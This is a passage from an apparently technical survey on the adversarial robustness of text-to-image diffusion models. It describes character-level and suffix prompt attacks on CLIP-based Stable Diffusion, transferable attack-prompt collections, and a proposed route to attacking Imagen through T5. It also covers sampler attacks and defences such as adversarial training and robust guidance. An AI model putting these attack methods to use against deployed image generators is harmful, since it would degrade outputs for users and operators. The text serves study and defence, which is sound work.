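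The result still depends on how the test is designed. An error counts as harmless when the test detects no difference, so using fewer pictures would raise the score by making differences harder to detect. Conversely, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would label about 5% of errors harmful even for a perfectly robust model.

The CLIP-based filter is a more serious problem. Zhuang and colleagues look for the string that moves CLIP's text vectors as far as possible, while ProTIP excludes prompts whose vectors have moved too far. If a typing error moves the vectors far enough, the filter may exclude the prompt as a change of meaning, even though a person would still understand it. Because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, this could hide some of its worst errors. Filtering with a different encoder or human readers would be safer.

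At a score of 92%, a user who makes one random typing error has an 8% chance of a worse result, but an attacker who can test all 200 errors in the example would find 16 that work. Robust accuracy for classifiers describes the attacker's situation, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

### Replacing one object with another

Making an object disappear is easier than choosing what replaces it. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a specific other object by adding five word pieces to the prompt. Their search moves the text vectors towards those of the target prompt and away from those of the original:

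$$S(x')=\cos\big(\tau(x'),\tau(x_{\text{target}})\big)-\cos\big(\tau(x'),\tau(x_{\text{original}})\big)$$

The experiment covered 100 pairs of prompts, with ten searches per pair and five generated pictures per search. A search succeeded if most of the pictures matched the target, as judged by a model that agreed with human raters in 86% of cases. The overall success rate was 26.4%, far below the rates for attacks that only have to remove something.

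Success depended strongly on the direction of the change. Turning a swan swimming in a lake into a horse failed in all ten attempts, but turning the horse into a swan succeeded in nine of ten. Some pairs worked fairly well both ways, such as a man and a woman reading in a library, which succeeded 70% of the time in one direction and 50% in the other. For a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest, neither direction worked.

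Shahgir and colleagues expected the more natural sentence to be the easier target, but a language model's estimate of how natural each sentence is had almost no correlation with success. Two other measures predicted success better. The first is how many of 64 pictures show the target when the image model is asked for it directly. The second is whether the target prompt's text vectors are less similar than the original prompt's to those of a version with the object left blank, such as "A ___ swimming in a lake". The table gives the average success rate, with the number of cases in brackets.

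| How often the model draws the target when asked | Target less similar to the blank prompt | Target at least as similar |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 60% (27) | 17.2% (31) |
| less than 90% | 17.4% (23) | 4.7% (19) |

It makes sense that an attack has difficulty producing a picture that the model can't reliably draw even when prompted for it directly. The second measure is harder to interpret, because it's a correlation over 50 pairs and doesn't show why similarity to a blank prompt should matter.

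The added words often name the target in another way. To replace a guitar with a piano in a music shop, the search added "serendipity upright three bank piano". To replace a backpack with a cabin, it added five words that included "cottages". When Shahgir and colleagues banned the exact name of the target, the search found synonyms or split the name into pieces, such as "ca st le". It isn't very strange for a model to draw a piano when the prompt contains the word "piano", even if the prompt also mentions a guitar.

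The attack of Zhuang and colleagues, whose search could use only single characters, could still remove an object from the image but couldn't introduce a chosen one. For example, it removed a flower from under a bee but failed to replace it with a leaf. A short meaningless string can apparently destroy information in the text vectors much more easily than it can add any.

### Newer systems and other text encoders

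Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026), in *RT2I-Bench*, compared prompt attacks on recent text-to-image systems. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested, so the weakness isn't limited to early versions of Stable Diffusion. A typical attack or an accidental error would do less damage.

Glentis and colleagues also collected 1,439 prompts that make a wide range of systems produce mismatched or attacker-chosen pictures. Shahgir and colleagues had found that their suffixes didn't transfer between text-to-image models. The two results are compatible, because prompts can be selected for working on many models even if most prompts don't transfer. Such a collection is useful for testing a new model, but the model will fail on more of these prompts than on prompts an attacker made for one other model.

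An attack prompt may also transfer between models simply because it asks for something difficult to generate, such as two objects that are hard to combine. Du and colleagues' examples of ATM prompts that worked on DALL-E 2 and Midjourney consist mostly of ordinary English words. A string of odd characters that worked on several models would be better evidence that their text encoders share a weakness.

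This distinction matters for Imagen, whose text encoder is T5. Daras and Dimakis asked in 2022 whether Imagen also has a hidden vocabulary, and attacks optimised on CLIP can't show whether it does. T5 splits words differently and was trained only on text, so there is little reason to expect that a five-character string designed for CLIP would mislead it. Shahgir and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as treating a prompt more like a loose collection of words than a language model does. T5 might therefore be better at detecting that a stray string doesn't belong, or at interpreting "daog" as "dog", but this needs testing.

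Other results are more likely to carry over. The mountain disappeared behind the peafowl, although the encoder had processed both prompts correctly, and a pixel-space denoiser with T5 could have the same problem. Ambiguous words such as "bat" remain ambiguous for any encoder. Made-up words could also work, since some of Millière's worked on DALL-E mini, which doesn't split words the way CLIP does.

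Imagen's weights are closed, but it uses T5 as its text encoder without further training, and T5's weights are public. An attacker could therefore repeat the search of Zhuang and colleagues on T5 and would need Imagen only to test the resulting strings. DeepFloyd IF also uses T5 and has public weights, so researchers could run the whole experiment there first. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5. In those models, a string that disrupts only CLIP's vectors leaves T5's largely intact, and the damage to the image depends on how much the denoiser relies on each encoder.

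## Adversarial training applied to generators

Adversarial training is the most successful defence for image classifiers, so researchers have also tried it against attacks on text-to-image models, applying it to the denoiser and the text encoder. The method used for classifiers works on the text encoder with few changes, but applying it unchanged to the denoiser ruins the model.

### Why a denoiser has to change its answer

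Adversarial training of a classifier assumes that the correct label stays the same when the attacker changes the image. A denoiser is trained to predict the noise in its input, so changing the input also changes the correct output.

Take a picture that consists of a single brightness value, $x_0 = 1$. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, the picture has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. If the noise is $\epsilon = 0.5$, the denoiser receives

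$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$$

and should output 0.5. Now an attacker adds 0.06, so the denoiser receives 1.16. The picture still contributes 0.8, which leaves 0.36 for the noise, and the correct output is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. In general,

$$x_t+\delta=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big)$$

so a perturbation $\delta$ moves the correct output from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+\delta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

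Adversarial training as used for classifiers would train the denoiser to keep its output at 0.5. Its estimate of the clean picture would then be (1.16 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1.075, so the perturbation of 0.06 would become an error of 0.075 in the picture. An output of 0.6 would give the correct estimate, 1. A denoiser whose output never changed with its input would predict the same noise for every picture and couldn't remove any.

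*What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference between invariance and equivariance. An invariant model gives the same output when its input changes, while an equivariant model changes its output by a matching amount. The final version, *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026), reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained for invariance had an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training. On a set of butterfly pictures, the model came closer to the right distribution only when the invariance term had less weight.

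Strict equivariance isn't quite right either. The example assumes that the picture's value is known to be 1, but real pictures vary, so a denoiser that receives 1.16 instead of 1.1 can't tell whether the noise or the picture is brighter. Suppose brightness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s = 0.5$. The best prediction then attributes only part of the change to noise:

$$\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}=\frac{0.36}{0.52}\approx 69\%$$

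The other 31% of the change is part of the image. Strict equivariance treats all of the change as noise, so a model trained for it should lose some of the real variation between images.

### Training on corrupted pictures

Briglia and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary denoising loss:

$$\mathcal L=\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}},t)-\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big)\big\|^2$$

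$$x_t^{\text{adv}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\delta)$$

The second term is zero when the denoiser's output changes by exactly $\delta$. $\delta$ is added to the noise before scaling, so the attacker's 0.06 in the example corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$.

The perturbation comes from a single gradient step from a random starting point. It may be about as large as the noise itself at the noisiest denoising steps, but its size limit shrinks to around 8/255 as the picture becomes clear. The gradient step is meant to find the perturbation that changes the output most. Some of that change is correct, so this isn't necessarily the perturbation that the denoiser handles worst.

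The method is mainly meant to handle damaged training data, which is common in datasets collected from the web. Briglia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images and compared the generated images with clean ones. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations, on a scale where CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Training pictures | Noise level | FID, ordinary training | FID, adversarial training |
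|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 7.20 | 28.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | none | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | none | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

An ordinary model reproduces the noise because most of its training pictures contain it. The adversarially trained model leaves most of it out, even without information about which pictures are noisy or how strong the noise is. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures, adversarial training lowered FID from 97.6 to 83.8 at the weaker noise level and from 129.4 to 80.3 at the stronger one.

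With clean training data, the method makes the generated pictures considerably worse. FID is four to six times as high as with ordinary training, although Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight. On all three datasets, the adversarially trained model did worse when trained on clean pictures than on noisy ones. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, which suggests that the method removes a similar amount of fine detail whether that detail is noise or real texture. Briglia and colleagues describe the model's pictures as smoother, with less background clutter, and compare the trade-off to the one between clean and robust accuracy in classifiers.

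Choosing the perturbation deliberately mattered. With random perturbations, the CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 79.21 at the weaker noise level, worse than with ordinary training, and 68.04 at the stronger one. The adversarially trained model also produced fewer near-copies of its training images, though the missing detail in its outputs may account for part of that reduction.

### The model's own errors as the opponent

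*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to solve a problem that exists without any attacker. In training, the denoiser always receives a real image with the right amount of noise, but during generation it receives the output of its own previous step, which contains errors because its predictions are imperfect and the sampler takes large steps. These inputs differ slightly from those in training, and the errors can accumulate.

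Their solution starts from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over all input distributions close to the one used in training. If the model's own intermediate pictures fall within that range, the model has learned to handle them too. Wang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to predicting noise with a suitably perturbed input. Since they can't compute that exact perturbation, they train on the worst one within a limit $\eta$:

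$$\min_\theta \sum_t \mathbb E_{x_0,\epsilon}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\Big\|^2\right]$$

This objective has the same min-max structure as the one Madry and colleagues used for classifiers. The loss is the denoising error, and the target moves with $\delta$ as in the one-dimensional example, whereas a classifier's label stays fixed. The worst-case perturbation stands in for the model's own accumulated error, whatever that turns out to be, rather than for an attacker's change to the input.

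In research on generators, "adversarial" can also mean training a second network to tell generated pictures from real ones. *ADT* (2025) addresses the same mismatch this way, without perturbing inputs to find a worst case.

Wang and colleagues use a form of adversarial training in which each backward pass updates both the perturbation and the model, so they don't need to run a full attack before each model update. For the same number of model updates, it takes about as much compute as ordinary training. It was 2.6 times as fast as training with PGD and gave similar or better results.

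The fine-tuned models were pixel-space models of the same type as Guided Diffusion. The table gives FID with a standard random sampler, which normally needs many more steps than the 5 to 50 used here. One comparison model received the same amount of further ordinary training. Another, from earlier work by Ning and colleagues, was trained on inputs with small random perturbations, but its training target didn't change with the perturbation.

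| Pictures | Sampling steps | Original model | More ordinary training | Random perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 22.62 | 21.94 | 20.09 | 15.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.55 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 5 | 76.92 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 10 | 27.63 | 27.82 | 22.60 | 19.18 |
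| ImageNet, 64×64 | 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

Adversarial training improved image quality in most of these tests, while further ordinary training hardly helped. The largest gain was on ImageNet with five sampling steps, where each step is long and the errors are large. With 50 steps, random perturbations worked about as well as adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that needs only one to eight steps. At eight steps, adversarial training lowered its FID from 12.62 to 10.68 and hardly changed how well the images matched the prompt.

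Wang and colleagues got better pictures on clean data, while Briglia and colleagues got worse ones. Classifiers also usually get worse on clean data after adversarial training. The size of the perturbations probably explains part of the difference between the two papers. The largest setting in Wang and colleagues' work changes a picture by an $L_2$ distance of at most 2.5, while Briglia and colleagues' limit allows about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture at the noisiest steps. Wang and colleagues also started from a finished model, which had already learned the fine detail.

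Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues didn't show that their models resist attacks. FID without an attack measures picture quality.

### Attacking the sampler

Briglia and colleagues attacked their own models. Their attacker has white-box access and alters the partly denoised image between denoising steps, by about as much as the noise the sampler adds at that point. The simplest attack takes one gradient step each time. The strongest takes 20 PGD steps and averages the gradient over five noise draws. The table gives the FID of the final images.

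| Steps attacked, out of 1,000 | Ordinary model, one gradient step | Ordinary model, averaged PGD | Adversarially trained, one gradient step | Adversarially trained, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 57.6 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 132.7 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 196.0 | 90.7 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 248.6 | 127.7 | 132.6 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the FID, but the pictures were still badly damaged when the attacker could alter most of the steps.

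A stronger attack might do more damage. Averaged PGD was hardly better than a single gradient step, although it takes far more computation. This is possibly because each of its 20 steps covers only a twentieth of the budget, so a pixel value usually gets close to the limit only if nearly every step moves it the same way. PGD attacks on classifiers usually take larger steps relative to the budget. The attacks also try to disrupt the current denoising step rather than do the most harm to the finished picture. They are partly adaptive because they account for the defended model's gradients and randomness, but an attack aimed at the finished picture would be a harder test.

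This attacker must control the sampler while it runs, and Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to study the model, not as a practical threat. Someone who uploads a perturbed picture for editing doesn't have that control. The results therefore don't show whether equivariant training would help against AdvDM or PhotoGuard, especially in a latent model, where the perturbation passes through an image encoder that this training doesn't change.

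*Finding DoRI* (2025) applies adversarial fine-tuning to a more concrete threat. Its attack, DoRI, searches for text vectors that make a diffusion model reproduce a memorised training picture, and the defence fine-tunes the model against those vectors. The fine-tuned model also resisted UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for prompts. The paper argues that a model that withstands the strongest available attack should withstand weaker ones too, but concedes that other methods might succeed. The failed defences on RobustBench suggest that this caveat is more convincing than the argument.

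### A text encoder that tolerates typing errors

A text encoder is more like a classifier, because "a red ball" and "a red bxll" should give the same result. Invariance is therefore the right goal. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to achieve it with a method called LEAF. For each caption $S$, they minimise

$$\min_\theta \sum_{S}\;\max_{S':\,d(S,S')\le k,\;S'\in\mathcal C(S)}\big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S)-f_\theta(S')\big\|^2$$

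Here $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ is the new one, $d$ is the edit distance in characters, and $\mathcal C(S)$ is the set of permitted changes. The training needs no labels or images. The new encoder is trained to match the vector that the original encoder gives the correctly spelled caption, so it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without retraining the denoiser.

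PGD doesn't suit single characters, so LEAF uses a simple search:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption, put a space at each in turn, and keep the position where this moves the text vector furthest from its target.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most damaging one.

LEAF's attack tests the same number of changes for every caption, so a graphics card can process a whole batch at once. Attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of Charmer, a more thorough attack. Encoders trained with the different attacks were almost equally robust. After one round of training, a small CLIP model's accuracy under attack was 59.8% with LEAF and 60.2% with either version of Charmer.

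During training, the attack may change a caption only if the result contains fewer English words than before, so it can break a word but can't turn "ball" into "bell". Without this rule, the encoder would learn to give both words the same vector. In one experiment, training the text encoder without the rule lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog", so a text encoder that confuses words also makes CLIP worse at recognising pictures.

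Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured robustness by having CLIP sort news texts into four topics while Charmer changed one character in each text. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest, all with the ordinary image encoder.

| CLIP model | Text encoder | News, clean | News, attacked | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | ordinary | 74.4% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
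| ViT-L/14 | LEAF | 73.9% | 60.1% | 73.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | ordinary | 71.1% | 37.6% | 77.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | LEAF | 71.1% | 50.2% | 77.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | ordinary | 67.3% | 35.8% | 77.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | LEAF | 67.3% | 47.4% | 76.3% |

LEAF recovered about half of the accuracy that the ordinary encoder lost under attack for the smallest model, and somewhat over a third for the other two. For a ViT-L/14 model with a robust image encoder, training on random typing errors raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, while training on the most damaging errors LEAF could find raised it by 18.7 points. The ordinary encoder's accuracy was close to zero when four or more characters were changed. LEAF was more accurate than the ordinary encoder at every number of changes up to five, although it was trained on only single-character changes.

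### The effect on generated pictures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the new encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger version that uses two CLIP text encoders. They attacked the prompts with Charmer, using the objective from Zhuang and colleagues' five-character attack and keeping the rule against new English words.

When one or more characters in a caption were changed, SDXL's pictures matched the original caption clearly better with LEAF's encoders than with the ordinary ones. The researchers scored this match using a different CLIP model and the original caption, so the altered spelling couldn't directly distort the score. In five examples with two changed characters per caption, SDXL produced completely different pictures for two captions with the ordinary encoders. With LEAF's encoders, all five pictures resembled those for the correctly spelled captions, though some had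 errors such as the wrong number of objects.

Charmer is a reasonable adaptive test here because it searches against the defended encoder and doesn't depend on gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. However, it tries only some of the possible changes. A tester could try every one-character change. A 60-character caption has 121 places for a replacement or insertion, so an alphabet of 100 characters gives about 12,000 altered captions. Trying them all would give the exact worst case for one-character changes, which nobody can compute for pixel perturbations.

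Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't study attacks that replace whole word pieces, because these often change the meaning. They also didn't study attacks that alter text and picture together. An attacker who judges prompts by the finished pictures might find weaknesses that don't show up in the text vectors. If the encoder represents an object properly but the denoiser drops it, as happened with the mountain and the peafowl, a better encoder can't bring it back.

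### The price compared with classifiers

In the table above, the LEAF encoders lost at most 0.5 points of accuracy on clean news texts and 3.0 points on clean ImageNet pictures. Robust classifiers lose more, about 8 points on average in Bunzel's comparisons for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a one-character change is a much weaker attack than the usual pixel budget. Under these attacks, the ordinary text encoder still classifies 36% to 45% of news texts correctly, while an ordinary image classifier gets almost no pictures right.

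The training method may matter as much as the type of input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested CLIP image encoders trained to keep their original vectors under pixel changes of up to 2/255. For ViT-L/14, this training lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by only 1.7 points and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 47.6%. The limit on pixel changes was half of the one in Bunzel's ImageNet figures, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller loss in clean accuracy comes from the method.

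Performance on clean inputs can also drop more in other tasks. For the largest of the three CLIP models, using robust text and image encoders together lowered the success rate at finding the picture that belongs to a caption from 60.6% to 56.0% on clean captions. When two characters in the caption were changed, the robust encoders raised the success rate from 37.5% to 48.7%.

Denoisers have no direct equivalent of clean accuracy, but the computation needed for training is easier to compare. The single gradient step that Briglia and colleagues use raises it to about 2.5 times the usual amount, compared with about nine times for a classifier trained against a ten-step attack. Wang and colleagues' method adds almost no computation, and neither method slows generation.

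## Steering generation with a classifier: GLIDE and robust guidance

Adversarial training can also help a diffusion model without changing the model's weights. A classifier can steer generation towards a chosen class, and an adversarially trained classifier seems to do this slightly better than an ordinary one. The improvement comes from a side effect of adversarial training that has little to do with security.

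### Gradients that people can recognise

Following a classifier's gradient can turn a photograph of a dog into an image the classifier labels "cat". An ordinary classifier changes its label after a small alteration that looks like meaningless noise. If the classifier was adversarially trained, the picture has to change much more, and it starts to look like a cat. Researchers say such classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients.

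Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, credit an earlier paper by Tsipras and colleagues with the discovery. They used it to generate pictures with no generator at all. For a class $y$, they drew a random starting image $x_0$ from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of that class, then ran PGD to make the classifier more confident in $y$:

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x',y)$$

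This is a targeted attack, but it produced a recognisable picture, even though the ImageNet classifier used to generate it was only 45% accurate. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned sketches of animals into realistic images.

These pictures did well on one standard measure of quality and badly on another. The Inception Score is high when the Inception classifier labels each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers and so make Inception very confident too.

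A simplified example shows why adversarial training might align a classifier's gradients with what people see. Suppose a classifier tells horses from zebras using stripe strength, which differs by 10 between the animals, and a faint texture pattern, which differs by only 0.1 but very reliably. An ordinary classifier can rely heavily on the faint pattern. An attacker who may change each measurement by 0.5 can easily reverse that pattern but can hardly affect the stripes. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely on stripes, so its gradient for "zebra" points towards adding them.

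The faint pattern may be meaningful too. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model to make small, realistic changes that turn a picture into a member of another class. Ordinary classifiers usually recognised the new class. Robust classifiers often kept the old label, especially when they had been trained against larger perturbations. A robust classifier's gradient may be easier to recognise partly because the classifier ignores small details, including some that matter to people. The experiment used only one classifier architecture and two sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

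### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer a diffusion model, a technique called classifier guidance. It follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a noisy image $x_t$ given a class $y$ is

$$p(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x_t$ removes $p(y)$, which doesn't depend on the image:

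$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, because its noise prediction is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$. A classifier supplies the second. Multiplying everything by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and adding a scale $s$ for the classifier's influence gives the guided prediction:

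$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t,t)$$

The sampler subtracts part of this prediction from the image, so each step moves the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in $y$. A step of a targeted PGD attack follows the gradient of the same log-probability, but guidance uses the gradient's size as well as its sign and has no perturbation budget. Instead, the denoiser pulls the image back towards plausible pictures at every step. A larger $s$ gives the classifier more influence relative to the denoiser.

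An off-the-shelf classifier would guide generation poorly because most of the images it would have to classify are very noisy. It was not trained on such images, so its labels and gradients are unreliable for them. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on images with the same range of noise levels as the denoiser, and gave it the time step $t$ as an input.

Their first results still looked somewhat like an attack. When they guided a model trained without class labels at a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but people couldn't see that class in them. Raising the scale to 10 brought the probability to nearly 100% and made the class visible. FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10. Stronger guidance from a classifier with meaningless gradients would be unlikely to help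 this much, so training the classifier on noisy images had probably aligned its gradients to some extent. The pictures also became less varied. Recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at scale 10.

### Do the scores improve because the classifier is fooled?

Both FID and the Inception Score rely on the Inception classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether classifier guidance improves these scores only because it acts as an adversarial attack on such classifiers. The guiding classifier and Inception are different networks, so the attack would have to transfer from one to the other, as it had to for the pictures of Santurkar and colleagues.

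Ho and Salimans avoided the problem by removing the classifier. Their method, classifier-free guidance, works as described earlier for text-to-image models, but with a class label instead of a prompt. They trained a single network to make predictions both with and without the label by replacing the label with an empty one in some training examples (10% or 20% in their best models).

Classifier-free guidance imitates the gradient of an implicit classifier, $p(x_t\mid y)/p(x_t)$. With perfect denoisers, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions would equal that gradient up to a scale. But real denoisers are unconstrained networks, so the difference generally isn't the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans conclude that classifier-free guidance can't be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier.

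On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 2.43, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. However, each step runs the denoiser twice, and with half as many steps the FID was 3.04. Good scores therefore don't require a classifier's gradient, but the scores from classifier guidance could still have come partly from fooling Inception. Having people judge the images is a better test of this.

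### GLIDE: human raters disagree with CLIP

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared the two kinds of guidance on their pixel-space text-to-image model. A prompt isn't one of a fixed list of classes, so they used CLIP in place of a classifier. If $f$ is CLIP's image encoder and $g$ its text encoder, each step shifts the average of the next image, $\mu_\theta$, towards a closer match with the caption $c$:

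$$\hat\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t\mid c)+s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

$\Sigma_\theta$ is the variance of the sampler's noise at that step. Others had already guided diffusion models with the public version of CLIP, but typically needed random image transformations and extra loss terms to get recognisable pictures. Nichol and colleagues trained a new CLIP on noised images and got pictures of equal or better quality without these additions.

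Classifier-free guidance traded off image quality and variety better than CLIP guidance, or nearly as well, on the automated measures except the CLIP score, which CLIP guidance raised much more. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that did the scoring, so they showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic or matched the caption better. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

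| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| none | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

An Elo difference of $d$ corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so images made with classifier-free guidance should beat those made with CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on matching the caption. CLIP guidance had the better CLIP score, however.

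Part of the gain in CLIP score from CLIP guidance did reflect a better match to the caption, though. By the same formula, CLIP-guided pictures should beat unguided ones 69% of the time on matching the caption, but only 52% of the time on realism.

The human ratings fit Nichol and colleagues' suspicion but don't prove it. The guiding CLIP and the scoring CLIP were different networks, so an adversarial effect would again have to transfer between them. They were also trained in similar ways, so both might score some visible feature more highly than people do. Adding slight noise to the pictures before scoring could help separate these explanations, because it would weaken the effect of a fragile perturbation much more than that of a visible feature.

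### An adversarially trained guide

GLIDE's CLIP had learned to handle random noise but not deliberate perturbations. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained a classifier on both. They used ImageNet at 128×128 pixels and the same classifier architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol. Each training step had four parts:

1. Pick a labelled picture and a random time step, and add the corresponding amount of Gaussian noise.
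2. Attack the noisy picture with up to seven PGD steps, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
4. Train the classifier to give the attacked picture its correct label.

Stopping the attack early matters because a very noisy picture is already hard to classify, and a full attack on top of the noise could be too hard for a classifier that has only begun to learn. The attack budget is small enough that, spread evenly over the picture's 49,152 values, it changes each by less than one brightness step.

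Kawar and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients almost unconstrained. Their proof adds the same arbitrary function of the image to every class's raw score, which changes the scores' gradients but not the loss. However, guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, in which the added function cancels out, so the proof doesn't apply to guidance. A weaker form of the argument still holds, since ordinary training constrains the classifier's outputs only at the training images, while adversarial training also constrains them a short way along the gradient.

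They then used the new classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's existing class-conditional diffusion model. The table compares the methods on 50,000 generated images each, with each classifier at its best guidance scale.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

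Most of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all. Making it robust lowered FID by only another 0.12. Some of the higher precision came from a stronger guidance scale (1 instead of 0.5), but the robust classifier still had better precision and recall when both classifiers used a scale of 1.

Human raters also showed a modest preference for the robust classifier's pictures. Kawar and colleagues showed them 200 pairs, with the two pictures in each pair made from the same class and random seed. Across 5,018 answers, raters preferred the robust classifier's picture 40.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 32.4% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. This is more convincing than the FID result, since fooling Inception wouldn't influence human raters.

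Adversarial training may not have caused the whole difference, because Kawar and colleagues trained their robust ImageNet classifier from scratch but used a ready-made ordinary one, so other training settings differed too. On CIFAR-10, where they trained both, the best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance. Guidance made so little difference there that the experiment provides little evidence about which classifier is better.

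### Robust gradients after classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance has made the choice of classifier largely irrelevant for generating a picture from a prompt. *Generative Models* (2026) explains the advantage of this method in a way that fits the horse and zebra example: a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label correctly, while a model of $p(x_t\mid y)$ has to account for the whole image.

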